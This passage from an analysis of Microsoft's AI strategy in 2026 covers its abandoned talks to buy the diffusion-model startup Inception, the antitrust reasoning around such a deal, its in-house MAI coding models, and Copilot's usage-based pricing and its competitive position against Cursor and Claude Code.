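Its models write text by diffusion, a technique more common in image generators. An ordinary language model generates one token per run, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs. A diffusion model starts with a rough, noisy version of a whole passage and corrects many tokens in each run, so it could finish the same answer in, say, 25 runs. Researchers told Reuters that the method can be unpredictable and may not work for the largest models. Some of those have around 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

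In October, Inception released Mercury 3, which is over 40 times larger than the company's first model. Inception rates it as roughly three times as capable and reports a speed above 1,000 tokens a second, according to Constantin (2026) in *Inception's Mercury 3*. But Inception compares it with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are among OpenAI's and Anthropic's smaller models. Nobody has yet shown that diffusion models can match the best models of any size.

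A fast, cheap model would still have suited Copilot, whose agents call a model many times for one task and whose costs were rising in the spring. But Microsoft did not have to own Inception to get one, because its cloud service already offered Inception's models to developers.

Microsoft's talks with Inception apparently ended without a deal. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Inception. 星島日報's *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026) adds that the proposed deal includes performance bonuses for Inception's staff. It mentions Microsoft's earlier interest but not when or why it ended. Nvidia had not completed a deal when these reports appeared.

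Price may have been part of the problem. Nvidia's reported minimum is about half of what Inception wanted in May, although the bonuses could close some of the gap. Microsoft also had less need for a small, fast coding model after releasing its own in June. Nvidia wants Inception's technology and researchers for its Nemotron models, on which it has already spent tens of billions of dollars. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced a larger purchase, $12.93 billion for the site where developers share open models.

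### Why regulators would have worried less about Inception

Cursor sold a popular product that competed directly with Copilot, while Inception sold models to developers and had no comparable position in any market. Microsoft had its own language models by June, and a large stake in OpenAI, so a deal with Inception would have created a small horizontal overlap.

Suppose regulators had treated all of OpenAI's sales as Microsoft's, and the two together had 40% of the market for language models. Inception would have needed 1.25% of that market for its purchase to raise the HHI by 100 points (2 × 40 × 1.25), the American threshold. Inception was a two-year-old startup that had raised $50 million in its seed round, and its share was probably far smaller.

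Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection is a close precedent for a purchase of Inception. Like Inception, Inflection developed models and had few users, and it cost a similar amount. The British and Brazilian authorities cleared that deal without conditions. Buying Inception for $1 billion would have required Microsoft to make a US premerger (HSR) filing and inform the European Commission, but neither step implies a long investigation.

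Regulators could have raised the serious objection that Microsoft was removing a future competitor. Inception was one of few companies developing a different kind of language model, and the FTC was already asking whether Microsoft had given up some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. But an agency would have had trouble proving this objection in court, because Inception's technology was unproven at large scale and Google DeepMind was also working on diffusion for text. Fear of regulators is therefore unlikely to be why these talks failed.

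### Microsoft's own models

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, set up a "superintelligence" team in November 2025. The team released its first three models in April 2026, for transcribing speech, generating voices and making images, according to The Next Web. None could have replaced OpenAI's language models. In a March 2026 memo, Suleyman had set 2027 as the target for a leading general-purpose language model.

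At its Build conference on 2 June, Microsoft announced seven models, including its first coding model and its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft said it had trained both "without distillation from third-party models", according to mcp.directory's *Microsoft MAI Coding Models Explained* (2026). Distillation means training a model to imitate another model's answers. Cursor had built Composer on other companies' open models, so buying it would have done less for Microsoft's independence than developing its own models could.

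Microsoft must have been developing the coding model while it considered Cursor, since it could hardly have trained, tested and released one in six weeks. Its own model would have made Composer and the researchers behind it less valuable to Microsoft than to SpaceX. No report says whether this affected the decision.

Microsoft also hired people for its superintelligence team. By August, Ali Farhadi, the former head of Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, was leading the team. He told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that the team's long-term mission was self-sufficiency. GeekWire, which published the interview, also reported that Microsoft had added more former Ai2 researchers to the team. Unlike the mass hiring from Inflection, this kind of hiring normally needs no approval.

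Substack, a newsletter service, is the only other startup Microsoft is reported to have tried to buy, and it is not an AI company. Microsoft held talks with Substack, which it thought could help LinkedIn grow, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Information's *Microsoft Considered Buying Substack*. Those talks also ended without a deal.

The clearest progress towards the 2027 target came on 15 October, when Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them, about 3%, for each token, so it needs much less computing power to run than its size suggests. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026).

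Suleyman reportedly told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing power. The comparison was based on private tests of how well each model predicts text. Such tests are a reasonable measure of pre-training, but they are less useful for predicting how well the finished product will write code or follow instructions. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by then. In October Microsoft still had to do the post-training that turns a base model into a usable product, and it gave no release date. Microsoft could plausibly meet the 2027 target, but it would have to catch up with competitors that are also improving.

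The training run was cheap compared with buying Cursor. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, roughly $3,850 per chip per month, 16,000 chips for 38 days would cost about $77 million. This estimate leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and post-training, and GB200 chips may cost more to rent. Even at 20 times the estimate, the model would have cost about 3% of a $50 billion purchase.

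Microsoft still relies on other companies' models. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* that it built Decision-1.1, a model that makes routine choices inside software, on Google's open Gemma 4. It also still sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot.

### New prices and cheaper models in Copilot

Copilot's usage-based pricing took effect on 1 June. According to AlgeriaTech, customers now pay for AI work in credits, based on how many tokens the model reads and writes, and the monthly price per user is $19 for the Business plan and $39 for Enterprise. Companies whose agents work for hours can no longer use far more computing than they pay for, as heavy users could in April. They also have a reason to choose cheaper models, which Microsoft began supplying on 2 June.

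| Released in 2026 | Model | Intended use | Microsoft's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Light coding tasks | Better than Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 11 August | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | The same, with support for images | List price 73% below its predecessor's |
| 17 November | MAI-Code-2-Flash | Frequent, routine work | Matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price |
| 17 November | MAI-Code-2 | Difficult bugs and changes across many files | 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality at about 40% of the price |

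GitHub first offered MAI-Code-1-Flash to individual customers in VS Code (GitHub, 2026). On 26 June it extended the model to companies, though administrators had to switch it on (GitHub, *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, 2026). Microsoft had trained the model inside Copilot's "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and shows it the results, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash*. Much of Cursor's appeal came from how well its engineers had fitted the editor and the model together, and Microsoft was trying to do the same.

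The cost fell quickly between April and August. According to GitHub, customers still on annual plans based on requests were charged a quarter of a request each time they used the August version, whereas one request to Claude Opus 4.7 had counted as 7.5 in April. Developers could also download the model and run it without paying for each call, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash*, but few will have been able to, because Microsoft recommends a computer with more than 120 GB of memory.

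MAI-Code-2, a more ambitious model, cost an average of $0.31 per task on Microsoft's four coding benchmarks, compared with $0.76 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.31 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to DoNews's *微软编程 AI 模型* (2026). It reached 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's score, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Customers with routine work would have little reason to pay about 20 times as much for Opus's slightly higher score.

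The saving may shrink, because Microsoft calculated these costs with a 50% promotional discount, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026). If that discount applies to MAI-Code-2, its full cost is about $0.62 per task, which is 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cost and still about a tenth of Opus 5.5's.

Microsoft also says it has not yet tuned the new models for very long agent tasks. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes the models as meant for everyday work in companies. A developer who wants to hand over a large project and return hours later may therefore still choose an Anthropic or OpenAI model, in Copilot or in those companies' own agents.

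### Did building replace what Cursor offered?

Microsoft has built a good substitute for Composer. By November it had a coding model that was adapted to its own product and close to leading competitors on everyday tasks. The model cost far less than Cursor would have. Microsoft can save money whenever Copilot uses it instead of a model from Anthropic. On the July earnings call, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, called using a wider range of models "a margin improvement opportunity", according to Ehsan.

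Microsoft also had a substitute for Cursor's records of developers' work. In May, The Information reported that Microsoft's leaders wanted to train coding models on the work of the company's roughly 100,000 software engineers. Those engineers are less varied than Cursor's customers, but Microsoft can observe them closely and ask them to judge the results.

It is much less clear that Microsoft has won the popularity with developers that it could have gained by buying Cursor. The Information wrote in May that GitHub's usage and revenue were growing but that newer coding tools had overtaken it. It also reported frequent, major outages at GitHub, which better models would not fix. In JetBrains' surveys, Copilot lost its lead to Claude Code between January and the summer.

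Those surveys came too early to measure the effect of the August and November models. The customer figures available from Microsoft's earnings reports, for January and April, are even older and predate both the new pricing and the first in-house coding model, so they cannot show whether the strategy is winning customers. A later subscriber count would help, but revenue would be harder to interpret because usage-based billing can raise it even if the number of customers stays the same.

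Buying Cursor might not have solved this problem either. Cursor's share of developers fell over the same months, so Microsoft would have owned two products that were losing share to Claude Code. But Cursor's revenue was still growing quickly, and many of its customers had already rejected Copilot. A cheaper model gives those developers a reason to try Copilot again, but there is no evidence yet that they have.
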